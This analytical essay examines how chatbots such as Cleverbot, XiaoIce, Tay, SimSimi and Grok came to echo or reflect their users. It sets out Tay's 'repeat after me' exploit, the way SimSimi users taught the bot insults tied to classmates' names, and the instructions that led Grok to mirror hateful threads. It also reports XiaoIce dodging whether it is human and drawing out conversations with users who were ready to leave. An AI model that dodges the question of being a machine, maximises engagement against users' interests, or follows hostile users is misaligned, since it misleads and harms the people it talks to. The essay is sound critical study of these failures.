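Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, tested how chatbots answer sexual harassment. They searched 600,000 conversations with American customers and found abuse, mostly sexual, in about 5 percent. They wrote 109 typical remarks based on this abuse, sent them to a range of chatbots and collected 2,441 replies. Crowd workers rated how acceptable the coherent replies would be in a workplace. The workers preferred polite refusals and gave the lowest ratings to flirting and to insulting the user back.

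Four of the chatbots were data-driven, meaning they took or learned their replies from conversations. One, a retrieval system, insulted the user in 38 percent of its replies, and the raters placed it level with Captain Howdy, a chatbot built for sexual conversation. A neural network trained on Reddit comments gave replies that could pass for flirting 44 percent of the time.

Cleverbot did better. It sometimes refused politely, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of Alexa and Siri, whose companies had more control over their replies. Existor's filters may explain this. Or Cleverbot may have repeated suggestive remarks to users who turned it down, and learned their refusals through the same exchange of roles that made it claim to be human.

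The Reddit network's flirting is harder to explain, because its training data, 20,000 pairs of remarks, had been filtered to remove profanity. Cercas Curry and Rieser's earlier study, *#MeToo* (2018), concluded from this that biased data was not to blame and that people read flirtation into neutral words. When a user said "I love watching porn", for example, the network answered "Please tell me more about that!", which would be harmless on another topic. But a filter for swear words leaves plenty of flirtatious lines in place, so the experiment does not rule out biased data as a cause. It also shows that a program imitating people can make an innocent line offensive by repeating it in a different context.

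### Why a perfect copy would still mislead

Even with the infinite database Existor imagined, Cleverbot would respond the way people respond to Cleverbot, not the way they respond to each other. It would be terse, seldom say thank you, test its partner's intelligence and sometimes demand sex, because people do these things when they believe they are talking to a program. Someone who calls a chatbot a stupid robot may think no one is there to be hurt, so the insult doesn't show how they think strangers should be treated.

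Anonymity surely leads some people to drop their manners and tell a chatbot what they believe, so the log would include the lines of sincere bigots. But people also type things out of boredom, as an experiment or in play, and the log doesn't mark which lines are sincere. What people type also depends heavily on what the chatbot has just said.

*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) measured that dependence with a chatbot in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for university teams. More than 10 percent of the chatbot's conversations contained something offensive. When it answered an offensive remark with a line such as "I'd rather not talk about that", 92 percent of users offended again, compared with 47 percent when it added a question on another subject, such as who their favourite musician was.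 A log from the version without the question would contain far more abuse, though nothing suggests that its users had worse values.

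## How XiaoIce's makers chose which users to copy

Microsoft decided which users XiaoIce should resemble, discarded stored lines that did not suit that character, and trained a ranker to choose among the rest. These decisions could affect a reply more than the crowd's habits did.

### An 18-year-old girl

To design XiaoIce for the Chinese messaging service WeChat, Microsoft collected the conversations of millions of users and labelled each user's persona as "desired" or not. According to Zhou and colleagues, the label depended on whether the user's conversations contained improper requests, swearing, bullying and the like. Most of the desired users were young women, so Microsoft gave XiaoIce the persona of an 18-year-old girl who is affectionate, reliable and funny, and knows a great deal without showing off.

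This finding does not show that young women are politer than other people. If 60 percent of the users were young women and everyone was equally likely to swear, 60 percent of the desired users would be young women too. Zhou and colleagues do not describe the original group, say how many users counted as desired, or explain how much bad language disqualified someone. A program can also be polite and affectionate without posing as a girl, so Microsoft could have copied the way the desired users wrote without copying their age and sex.

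XiaoIce's makers gave different ages for it. Yongdong Wang, the Microsoft manager responsible for the project, described it as 17 in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016), and Shum and colleagues gave its age as 19 in 2018. When asked whether it had also been 18 the year before, XiaoIce said that it had made a wish to stay 18 forever.

XiaoIce's persona was a software profile with entries such as age, sex and interests. The entry for occupation was "AI chatbot", which might have kept XiaoIce from claiming to be human as Cleverbot did. But Zhou and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a new user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it replies that he'll know after chatting with it more. When he asks whether it is an AI chatbot, it answers, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you". Neither reply is false, but the first is evasive, and Zhou and colleagues write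 that makers should never confuse users about whether they are talking to a machine. Wang reported that many people needed ten minutes to realise that XiaoIce was not a person.

XiaoIce also claimed to have a human life, despite its persona. About two months later, when the same user said that a woman had just turned him down, XiaoIce replied, "What a coincidence! Someone also refused me today." The person who first wrote that reply may really have been turned down.

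### From billions of pairs to one reply

XiaoIce's first replies came from query–response pairs that Microsoft gathered from social networks, forums, bulletin boards and comments on news sites. After the launch in May 2014, the company also collected pairs from XiaoIce's conversations with its users. It had more than 30 billion of these by May 2018.

Before XiaoIce could use a pair, software rewrote the query so that it made sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It also tagged the pair with the topic, the emotion and opinion expressed, and whatever the company knew about the writer, such as age, sex and interests. Microsoft then kept only the pairs with an empathetic response that fitted XiaoIce's persona. It removed pairs that contained personal information, garbled code, spelling mistakes or "inappropriate content", a category that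 Zhou and colleagues do not define.

Cleverbot's filters had a narrower purpose. Existor's rules favoured longer lines and conversations without repetition, and largely banned swearing and explicit references to sex. Much of the filtering relied on lists of forbidden strings that staff compiled by hand. Existor did not publish how many lines the rules rejected.

Existor's rules did not separate a teenage girl's lines from those of a man of 53. Microsoft's filter removed the man's lines as well as the swearing, at least when the wording revealed that they were his. But a list of strings is easier to check, because anyone can read it and object to a word on it. It is hard to dispute a program's judgment that a sentence does not sound like XiaoIce.

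When a user sent a message, XiaoIce searched the filtered pairs by keyword and by meaning and collected up to 400 candidate replies. Later versions added up to 20 sentences from the neural generator and up to 400 from a separate store of public lectures and quotations in the news. Microsoft also filtered this store to fit XiaoIce's persona of an 18-year-old, so the chatbot could use a remark from a lecture as its own reply.

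The ranker scored every candidate on how well it followed the latest message, how well it suited the whole conversation, and how closely it matched the persona and the desired emotional tone. For a stored pair, it also compared the old query with the new one. The program then picked at random among the candidates that scored above a threshold. When someone in Wang's article repeatedly asked XiaoIce what it was doing, it first said it was chatting, then that it was chatting while playing Minesweeper and wearing a face mask, and the third time it replied, "Is this the only sentence you know?" The random selection may explain why its answers differed.

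With 400 candidates, a ranker can make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose that only one person in 100 would answer a sad message with affection, and that the 400 candidates are a fair sample of what people would say. The chance that at least one of them is affectionate is

1 − 0.99^400 ≈ 0.98.

A ranker that gives affection a lot of weight could therefore send an affectionate reply 98 percent of the time, even though 99 people in 100 would have said something else. A program that ignored affection when choosing among the same candidates would send one about 1 percent of the time. Real candidates are less varied than a random sample because the search retrieves similar conversations, but the filter would already have removed many of the cold replies.

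When no candidate was good enough, or the user's message contained something improper, XiaoIce sent an editorial response, a line that staff had written in advance. Zhou and colleagues advise against using "I don't know" because it is bland. They suggest "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?", which prompts the user to reply.

### What a good reply was

Microsoft trained the ranker on 50,000 dialogues that people had labelled by hand. They scored replies 0, 1 or 2, the same scale Microsoft later used to compare retrieved and generated replies. A reply scored 1 if it was acceptable and relevant. To score 2, it had to fit the persona, delight the user and be likely to drive the conversation forward.

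One of the published examples begins with a user who says, "I have a pain in my stomach."

| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| "Exercise is good for your health." | 0 |
| "Have you been drinking hot water?" | 1 |
| "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself." | 2 |

The middle reply asks about hot water, a common home remedy in China that might help. The reply with the best mark invites the user to keep talking. The marks are defined by warmth and whether a reply prolongs the conversation, with no criterion for whether it is true or leaves the user better off. A friend might well give the same invitation, and it does no harm when the stomach ache is mild, but a ranker that learns from these marks will score company above advice even when the pain is serious.

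The labellers who marked those dialogues had much more influence than ordinary users, because each mark helped set the preferences that the ranker applied to everyone's conversations, while a line typed by a user added only one candidate to a store of billions. Zhou and colleagues do not say who the labellers were or how often they disagreed.

Users unknowingly supplied the ratings Microsoft used to train XiaoIce to comment on photographs. Microsoft gave a comment 1 or 2 according to how often users had followed it up in XiaoIce's logs, and used randomly chosen comments as examples of 0. For a picture of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a comment that simply named the tower got 1, while "Should I help hold it?" got 2. The training data covered 28 million images with six comments each, far more than staff could have rated. User behaviour thus served as a reward, as it later did for some language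 models.

### Learning from its own replies

In January 2016, Wang wrote that 26 percent of the data in XiaoIce's chat software came from its own conversations with people, and that the bot had entered a "self-learning" loop. Zhou and colleagues reported 70 percent in 2018, but as a share of the replies sent, not of the data stored, so the two figures can't be used to measure how fast the loop grew.

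Zhou and colleagues also don't make clear whose sentences XiaoIce was reusing. A conversation with a bot contains both the user's replies to the bot and the bot's replies to the user. Cleverbot learned from the user's replies. If XiaoIce also stored its own replies, a sentence the ranker chose could go back into the database and be chosen again, so even a mild preference could grow into a strong one.

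To see how, suppose that 20 percent of the responses on the internet are affectionate, and that the ranker is twice as likely to choose an affectionate response as any other. If a share p of the stored responses is affectionate, the share s among the replies sent is

s = 2p / (1 + p).

At first p is 0.2, so 33 percent of the replies are affectionate. If 70 percent of the stored responses in each later round are the bot's earlier replies and the other 30 percent are new ones from the internet, the affectionate share of the replies rises to 45 percent, then to 55 percent, and eventually settles at about 72 percent. People on the internet are no more affectionate than before. The share rises because the program repeatedly applies the same preference to its own output, which would amplify a mistaken preference just as much.

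If XiaoIce stored only its users' answers, the effect would be weaker but would probably not vanish. A chatbot's own lines affect the people who abuse it, which suggests that people reply differently to an affectionate girl than to a rude robot. XiaoIce's persona would then influence what its users typed, and their lines would help maintain the persona.

XiaoIce's personality remained inconsistent despite the filter and the loop. In a long conversation that Zhou and colleagues present as a success, XiaoIce asks a user, "Don't you girls all have a thing with the rogues?", which sounds like something a man would say. It then says it has no parents, although in 2014 it told a newspaper reporter who wondered why it never got angry, "You should ask my father." Shum and colleagues list an inconsistent personality in long dialogues as XiaoIce's main technical limitation. The filter checked one pair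 at a time, so it could pass a sentence that suited an 18-year-old girl but contradicted what XiaoIce had said a minute earlier.

### Longer conversations as the goal

Microsoft measured success by conversation-turns per session, or CPS, the average number of exchanges in one sitting. Shum and colleagues expect a web search to take one turn and a personal assistant one to three, because the user wants a result and then wants to leave. They set the target for a social chatbot at ten or more. Zhou and colleagues give these figures for XiaoIce's first six versions:

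| Launched | CPS | Active users | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Retrieval-based text chat |
| July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | Answers from the Bing search engine |
| August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice |
| August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Live video, chat about music and films |
| August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural generation, phone calls |
| July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | New models of users' emotions |

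CPS rose most when Microsoft added images and voice, and it had already levelled off before Microsoft added neural generation. The table cannot show what caused each rise, because several things changed at once, including the users. But in one of Microsoft's controlled comparisons, the ability to comment on images doubled CPS in dialogues that contained them.

Zhou and colleagues point out that XiaoIce's average of 23 turns is well above the 9 they found for conversations between people. That does not make XiaoIce better company than a person, because people also stop talking when they have to go to work or have settled what they wanted to discuss. A few very long conversations can also raise an average. The longest on record lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, and one session like that among 1,000 would raise the average by about 7 turns.

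XiaoIce's makers anticipated some ways a bot could inflate its conversation-turns per session (CPS). A bot that keeps asking "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but its users will not come back. Microsoft therefore averaged CPS over one to six months and also counted active users. It added skills, such as reporting the weather, that shorten sessions because users get what they want sooner.

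Still, some of the design worked against users who were ready to stop. XiaoIce changed the subject when a user's messages became bland, such as "OK" or "I see", and the topic-changing feature as a whole raised CPS by 0.5 in a month-long test. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a user says "Ah! Boring" and then "Okay, I am going to bed". XiaoIce tells him to go ahead, but then brings up a song, sends it to him and offers to remind him about concert tickets.

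Microsoft verified that a person, not another bot, had taken part in the 29-hour conversation, but did not treat it purely as a success. Zhou and colleagues report that sessions are limited to 30 minutes to make users take a break for their health. The record presumably dates from before the limit. Zhou and colleagues also warn that people might become addicted to a personality so "perfect" that no human could match it. The limit restrains compulsive use, which would otherwise help the company meet the goal it had chosen.

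### Politically unwelcome answers

In China, Microsoft also had to consider what the government would tolerate. CNN's *Microsoft’s Chinese chatbot won’t talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* (2016) reported that XiaoIce avoided questions about the president, the Dalai Lama and the 1989 crackdown on protesters. It answered a question about the Dalai Lama with "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?" *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) quotes its reply to a message containing the words "topple the Communist Party": "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab". Eight months after withdrawing Tay, XiaoIce's American counterpart, Microsoft told Lui that it filtered "a range of topics" but would not say which.

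The filter did not catch everything. In March 2017, the Chinese company Tencent added two chatbots to its messaging service QQ, according to the BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts*. They were XiaoIce, under its Chinese name XiaoBing, and BabyQ, which Tencent had developed with the Beijing firm Turing Robot. Users then began to share the chatbots' awkward answers. XiaoIce had said, "My China dream is to go to America", a twist on President Xi Jinping's slogan for strengthening the nation. BabyQ had answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

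XiaoIce still depended on retrieval at the time, so a person probably wrote its line, which reads like a joke about the slogan. The line contains no insults or swear words, and plenty of 18-year-olds might say it, so nothing in it should trigger a filter for good manners and a girlish character. A list of banned topics wouldn't block it either, unless someone had thought to include the official slogan.

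BabyQ's answers are harder to explain because its makers did not publish how it worked. Some of the answers may not be genuine. In the most inflammatory screenshot, a user writes "Long live the Communist Party!" and BabyQ asks whether such a corrupt and useless system can live long. Reuters could not verify the screenshot (*Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country*, 2017).

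On Wednesday 2 August 2017, BabyQ was gone from QQ but XiaoIce was still available, according to a Financial Times report carried by BusinessLIVE as *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017). XiaoIce dodged a question about patriotism that day with "I'm having my period, wanna take a rest." By Friday, Tencent had confirmed to Reuters that both bots were offline "to undergo adjustments", without giving a reason. Liu noted in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that outsiders did not know whether the government had ordered the removal or Tencent had acted on its own. Tencent would have had good reason to act early, because a party congress was approaching and the authorities were tightening internet controls.

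Reuters tested both bots that Friday on other sites. The version of BabyQ still available on its developer's website now answered repeated questions about the party with "How about we change the topic". On WeChat, XiaoIce said it was "too young to understand" Chinese politics. It answered a question about Taiwan with "What are your dark intentions?" and one about the size of China's population with "The nation I most most most deeply love." The last reply suggests a crude rule that reacted to the mention of China, since the country's population is public information. XiaoIce had also been evasive in 2016, so the adjustments may have mostly extended an existing filter.

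Tencent later restored XiaoIce to QQ, but the bot disappeared from WeChat in 2019, according to Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China’s Lonely Men*. Li Di, who ran the independent company that took over XiaoIce from Microsoft in 2020, said that the developers had responded to their troubles with "an enormous filter system". It kept XiaoIce away from certain subjects, especially sex and politics, and he said it made the bot "dumber". Chinese language models operate under similar limits. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three, including Alibaba's Qwen, and found that all kept strictly to the government's line on sensitive subjects.

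### Safety, consistency and one company's taste

Chatbot makers have good reason to choose which users to copy, because an unselected log contains cruelty and a chatbot can't predict which user will take it to heart. Sixth Tone interviewed a man who had written to XiaoIce from a rooftop, saying that he was about to kill himself. It answered, "No matter what happens, I'll always be there," and he went home. One story can't show that XiaoIce saves lives, but most people would rather such a reply came from a carefully filtered store than from an unfiltered log.

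Selection also makes a chatbot easier to understand. Shum and colleagues argue that a consistent personality makes a bot more predictable and so helps users trust it. Jabberwacky had no consistent personality, and users called it a liar when it contradicted itself. XiaoIce was far from perfectly consistent, but its fixed age and preferred tone reduced some of that confusion.

Selection replaces the crowd's values with somebody else's, and a persona makes this hard to notice. When XiaoIce says it is too young to understand politics, a company's decision to avoid a subject looks like a teenage girl's modesty. An error message saying that the operator had blocked the question would be less charming but more honest. A user who enjoys XiaoIce's constant sympathy might likewise think it comes from her character, when in fact labellers gave sympathy higher marks because it kept people talking.

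Another objection to Microsoft's choice of a girl is that XiaoIce may not have behaved like the young women it was modelled on. The company chose them because, when it looked for people who did not make improper requests, it found mostly young women. But Li told Sixth Tone that 75 percent of XiaoIce's Chinese users were male. Some of the conversations were sexual, and in one that Sixth Tone saw, XiaoIce joined in enthusiastically. The Next Web titled a 2020 article *Microsoft's creepy teenage chatbot Xiaoice is getting its own company*.

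Li rejected the idea that XiaoIce should teach anyone values. He said the company had no comprehensive ethical guidelines on social values, except for crimes, and did not want the bot to become a "moral guardian". But sorting millions of people into desired and undesired is a judgment about values, even without written guidelines. A company that does this can choose only how openly to make that judgment and whom to consult.

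XiaoIce's users had supplied much of its conversation, but they had little say in what the company kept. When the new filters made the bot duller, members of a fan group complained that "we were used as tools to make her smart". In August 2020 the company began to let people create their own virtual partners and choose the name, sex, appearance and personality. This gave each user more control over the persona, but the company still controlled the filters.

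## Tay, SimSimi and users who teach a bot on purpose

XiaoIce's popularity in China led Microsoft to try a similar chatbot on Americans. It released Tay on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016, gave it the persona of a flippant young woman, and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. The company told people that the more they chatted with Tay, the smarter it would get. Some of them were trolls, users who deliberately give a learning system bad examples, and within a day Tay was praising Hitler. Tay became the standard example of a machine that learns its users' prejudices, although there is little evidence that it learned anything from them.

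### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the attack on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11 a.m. on launch day, someone opened a thread about Tay on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation. Its readers spent the afternoon baiting the bot, apparently at random and without knowing how it worked. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user accidentally discovered the command "repeat after me", which made Tay copy the text that came with it. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with proof that the trick worked.

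Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch. By then it had sent some 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute.

On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had filtered the bot, tried it on varied groups of users and stress-tested it, but had made a "critical oversight" about this attack, for which Lee took full responsibility.

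Vanian (2016) pointed out in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not explain what the oversight was. Lee also did not say whether Tay had learned anything from its users in those 16 hours, whether it looked up its replies or composed them, or which tweets resulted from the attack.

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Microsoft accidentally put it back online five days later during a test. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck sending "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, to more than 200,000 followers. Each of these tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so the bot may have been answering itself. Microsoft took it down again and never restored it.

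### Echoes, unprompted replies and staff scripts

The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed after telling it to "repeat after me" (article reproduced in Zeus News, 2016). *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) mentions a user who got Tay to repeat a white supremacist slogan.

A program can repeat a user's words without learning anything. ELIZA copied part of the user's sentence into its reply, and a "repeat after me" rule only has to copy more of it. flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me*, which draws on Thomas's work, argues that Tay's rule was left over from the freely available software behind ALICE. Thomas found such a command in ALICE's files, but that is circumstantial evidence, since any programmer might have written the same rule. Microsoft never said where Tay's rule came from.

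Repeating a user's text would be evidence that Tay had learned it only if Tay later said the same thing to someone else. Thomas at first wrote that it had, but withdrew the claim when he searched for examples and found none. As far as he could tell, Tay repeated the text once, and the trolls spread it themselves by retweeting it or posting screenshots.

By contrast, the Adversarial Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, lists Tay as a case of poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the data a system learns from. A later version, which PromptRiskDB copies, adds that trolls used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and that Tay then repeated their language unprompted to innocent users. Thomas made the same claim but withdrew it. The original entry cites only Microsoft's apology and a magazine article, and the apology doesn't mention any change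 to Tay's data.

Still, some of the offensive tweets did not repeat users' words. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* records that when someone asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay replied, "It was made up". Within 15 hours it both called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now". It praised Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former athlete, as a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a woman in another.

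We'd expect contradictions like these from a program that reuses many people's sentences, as Cleverbot did. But they don't show when Tay got the sentences. Microsoft built Tay from public data and lines written by its staff, and the public data could have contained all of these opinions before any trolls talked to Tay.

In *TayAndYou*, Smerity found that one of Tay's wittier replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier word for word. Smerity claims that most of the replies that attracted attention, whether clever or offensive, were near-copies of old tweets, and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. The post has too few examples to establish "most", and Smerity admits to speculating about Tay's design. But trolls who arrived in March are unlikely to have taught Tay a reply that was already on Twitter in February.

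An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine. That would make it a retrieval-based chatbot, as XiaoIce then was. Neff and Nagy also describe Tay as storing conversations and ranking possible answers, but their evidence comes from an article about XiaoIce. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objects to the word "learning" for recording strings of words, cutting them up and reassembling them. The objection is fair as a matter of language but makes little difference here, because Cleverbot inherited its users' manners through a method no more sophisticated than that.

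Microsoft could have used its own records to settle whether Tay learned from the trolls. If it did, its unprompted replies should have become more offensive during the day, and phrases that trolls typed in the afternoon should have appeared in replies to other people that evening. Thomas's timeline gives some evidence that it did not. Trolls had been abusing Tay for nearly six hours before anyone discovered the command, and in his judgment they had not corrupted it by then.

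Microsoft's staff seem to have written a few of Tay's replies themselves, including the most consistent opinions in its tweets. Several people who mentioned Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, got almost the same answer: "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post suspected that employees were editing Tay's tweets as the day went on, while Thomas thought that Microsoft had written a rule against trolls in advance. Some users protested against the supposed editing under the slogan #JusticeForTay. Tay also had safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, a black man whom New York police killed in 2014.

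The script about Gamergate did not protect the people Gamergate had targeted. A rule that reacts to a campaign's name will usually miss an insult that names only a person. The game designer Zoe Quinn, one of those targeted, posted a screenshot of Tay's insult and commented that it had taken "only" hours to ruin the bot. In a tweet that Fortune (2016) reproduces, Quinn blamed "content-neutral algorithms".

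Trolls could also exploit Tay's ability to comment on pictures. Smerity notes that it had only a small stock of remarks for them. A compliment that suits a selfie becomes praise of Hitler when the user sends a portrait of him, even if whoever wrote the compliment never intended that.

No one has published a count of how many tweets arose in each of these ways. The screenshots can't be used to estimate one, because people shared them for their shock value. If only one in 1,000 of Tay's 96,000 tweets had been offensive, that would still have been 96 tweets, enough to supply all the news coverage. Tay is poor evidence that a chatbot can absorb a crowd's values in 16 hours. It is good evidence that strangers could make a Microsoft account publish whatever they liked, and fair evidence that its makers had left offensive sentences in its data.

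A much more modest bot is a better example than Tay. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after it went live. The developer used the logs to trace its hostility towards Asians to one particularly vitriolic user. The developer let the bot keep talking to people instead of wiping its memory, and after a few months it was much less racist, though it occasionally relapsed. This is only an anecdote, but the developer could connect the bot's remarks to a person's messages, which nobody outside Microsoft could do for Tay.

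### Whose fault it was

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that Microsoft should have expected something of the kind, even if it could not have predicted this attack. The argument is about "learning software", which the paper defines as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays fixed after release, and somebody understands its code well enough to trace an error to its cause. Nobody has that understanding of a program that keeps changing, and its makers know this when they release it. They therefore know that it may do something they haven't foreseen, which is why the paper concludes that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

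They ask developers to control what such a program first learns from, to be open about what they don't know, and to test it for longer than other software. They also want stronger regulation, including boards like those that review university experiments on people.

Their most practical suggestion is that, for at least the first day, employees should have monitored Tay closely enough to stop offensive tweets before the public saw them. The trolls would then have had no audience and no way to tell whether their attack had worked. Microsoft could have afforded this. At five seconds per tweet, approving 96,000 tweets would take 133 hours, so eight or nine people working the full 16 hours could have read them all, with extra help at busy times.

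The weak point in Miller and colleagues' argument is its assumption that Tay's learning caused the trouble. A rule that copies the user's text behaves the same way every time, and a tester could have found it by typing three words. Thomas blamed poor quality control. Microsoft also had a warning from the year before, when the gossip publisher Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot that reposted fans' messages to post passages from *Mein Kampf*. If Thomas is right, Microsoft failed by existing standards for testing software, and no new duty is needed to show it. The argument fits better where users do change what a program will say next.

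Neff and Nagy think people and program produce a chatbot's behaviour together, so it is a mistake to look for one culprit. They call this symbiotic agency, and it includes the way people's ideas about a program affect what they do with it. They read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each by a different person, and found two common reactions, both of which they reject. Some people saw Tay as a victim, an innocent program that reflected how nasty human beings are. Others saw it as a threat, an early sign of machines out of control.

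The tweets show what onlookers thought of Tay, and Neff and Nagy make clear that they were not trying to explain how it worked. But their idea fits the cases where Tay repeated a user's words. A troll wrote the words, Microsoft's program published them under Tay's name, and Twitter provided the audience. If the troll had tweeted the slogan directly, few people would have noticed. Microsoft had advertised that Tay learned from conversation, so when Tay repeated the slogan, it looked as if the troll had converted Tay.

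### Why XiaoIce had less trouble

Lee presented Tay as a test of whether XiaoIce's success would carry over to "a radically different cultural environment". Neff and Nagy write that the same code was sociable in China and became a "racist sociopath" in the United States. The two chatbots differed in several ways besides their users, so comparing them doesn't isolate the users' effect.

Vanian attributed XiaoIce's better behaviour to censorship, since the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried to corrupt it. Santa Clara University quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who agreed and added that no one could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen massacre because censors would delete the messages. Censorship probably had some effect, as people who could lose their accounts are likely to be more careful. But a chatbot can be vile about women or foreigners without criticising the government.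 Censorship did not even prevent XiaoIce from making politically unwelcome remarks, such as one in 2017 about going to America.

Another possible reason is that many of XiaoIce's conversations were private. A reply on WeChat reaches one person, whereas Tay's tweets were immediately public, so trolls had more reason to provoke them. But XiaoIce also talked to users in public. Vanian reports that it was chatting with 15 million of its 40 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Its private replies could also become public, because users took screenshots of them.

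Filters are a more convincing explanation. Microsoft kept only the stored lines that suited XiaoIce's persona, and it had nearly two years to correct the bot's mistakes, while Tay faced a hostile crowd on its first day. Tay also had filters, but Microsoft did not describe them in enough detail for a comparison.

XiaoIce may have avoided Tay's echoes simply because it had no command that made it repeat a user's words, whatever China's laws or manners. Microsoft did not say whether it had one. Lee also referred to lessons from Japan, where people can speak far more freely than in China. Results from Japan would help separate the effect of censorship from other causes, but he gave none.

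### SimSimi and the names of classmates

The trolls who targeted Tay had to discover a hidden command, but SimSimi's makers invite users to write the bot's replies. In their App Store text, the makers tell users that they are really chatting with "tens of millions of minds".

SimSimi's developer attributed the bot's foul language to its users. The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017) quotes a notice in the Windows app store that describes SimSimi's words as "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer". PRI (2012) reported that after users in Thailand taught the bot to swear, the culture ministry complained and the developer agreed to remove every word on a list of Thai curses. The fix either did not last or did not go far enough. In 2016 a reporter for The Next Web still found most of what SimSimi said extremely rude or even racist, though that was one person's impression.

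BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* explains that any user could teach the app a response to a name, and that in March 2017 pupils in Ireland who typed in their own names got abuse. A woman quoted by TheJournal.ie said that if SimSimi didn't recognise a name, a user could attach any phrase to it, and everybody who mentioned that name would then see the phrase. She said the victim would not know who had written it.

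Schools wrote to parents about SimSimi, and its makers suspended the app in the Republic of Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. The City dates the suspension to 29 March. Irish users then got the message "I do not talk in Ireland for a while", quoted in the BBC's *SimSimi*. Children in Northern Ireland could still download the app, and police in County Down warned that its messages could be abusive and explicit.

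Replies to people's names are the easiest thing to teach such a chatbot, because so few users have taught it any. Suppose SimSimi has 10,000 replies to "hello" and picks one at random. If a bully adds ten insults, about one reply in 1,000 will be one of them. But if the bully adds ten insults as replies to a classmate's name, and nobody else has taught the bot that name, every reply to it will be an insult. This is the extreme case of a small group dominating a subject that most users never mention. A child who types her own name may see only replies written by one classmate, even though the makers tell people that they are chatting with millions of minds.

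A list of curse words would not catch "Nobody likes her", and users who want to swear can misspell the words. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, in which Song, Hong and colleagues analysed offensive language in 6,254,261 pairs of SimSimi messages, names deliberate misspelling as a weakness of companies' automatic filters. Refusing lessons about private individuals would be a better defence against the bullying, but the program would have to recognise ordinary people's names, which can also be common words or the names of singers.

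SimSimi's makers now also offer a "Personal SimSimi", which one owner manages. That makes it easier to hold someone responsible for its replies, but it is no longer a chatbot that everyone teaches together.

People teach SimSimi what to say to strangers, so their lessons are weaker evidence of what they believe than Cleverbot's log was. A lesson may be meant as a joke, a kindness or an attack. For example, a pupil who teaches SimSimi to call a classmate ugly may not think she is.

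Microsoft was more cautious with Tay's successor, Zo, which it released in December 2016. Zo avoided whole subjects, including politics and religion. Blocking a subject is harder to evade than blocking a list of curse words, but it refuses alike a user who insults Muslims and a Muslim who wants to talk about being bullied. The Muslim user may well take the refusal to mean that there is something improper about her religion.

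### Grok and the posts around it

In July 2025 a language model followed hostile users even though, by its maker's account, it had not learned from them. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on X (formerly Twitter). On 8 July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), it repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Musk explained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports.

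xAI gave a fuller explanation later that week, in an apology that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes. An update on the night of 7 July had brought back some discarded instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours, by coincidence about as long as Tay's first run on Twitter. A language model reads such instructions together with the user's post before it writes a reply. xAI tested them to find the harmful ones and blamed three, which Willison (2025) quotes. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and to be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have answered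 responsibly or refused.

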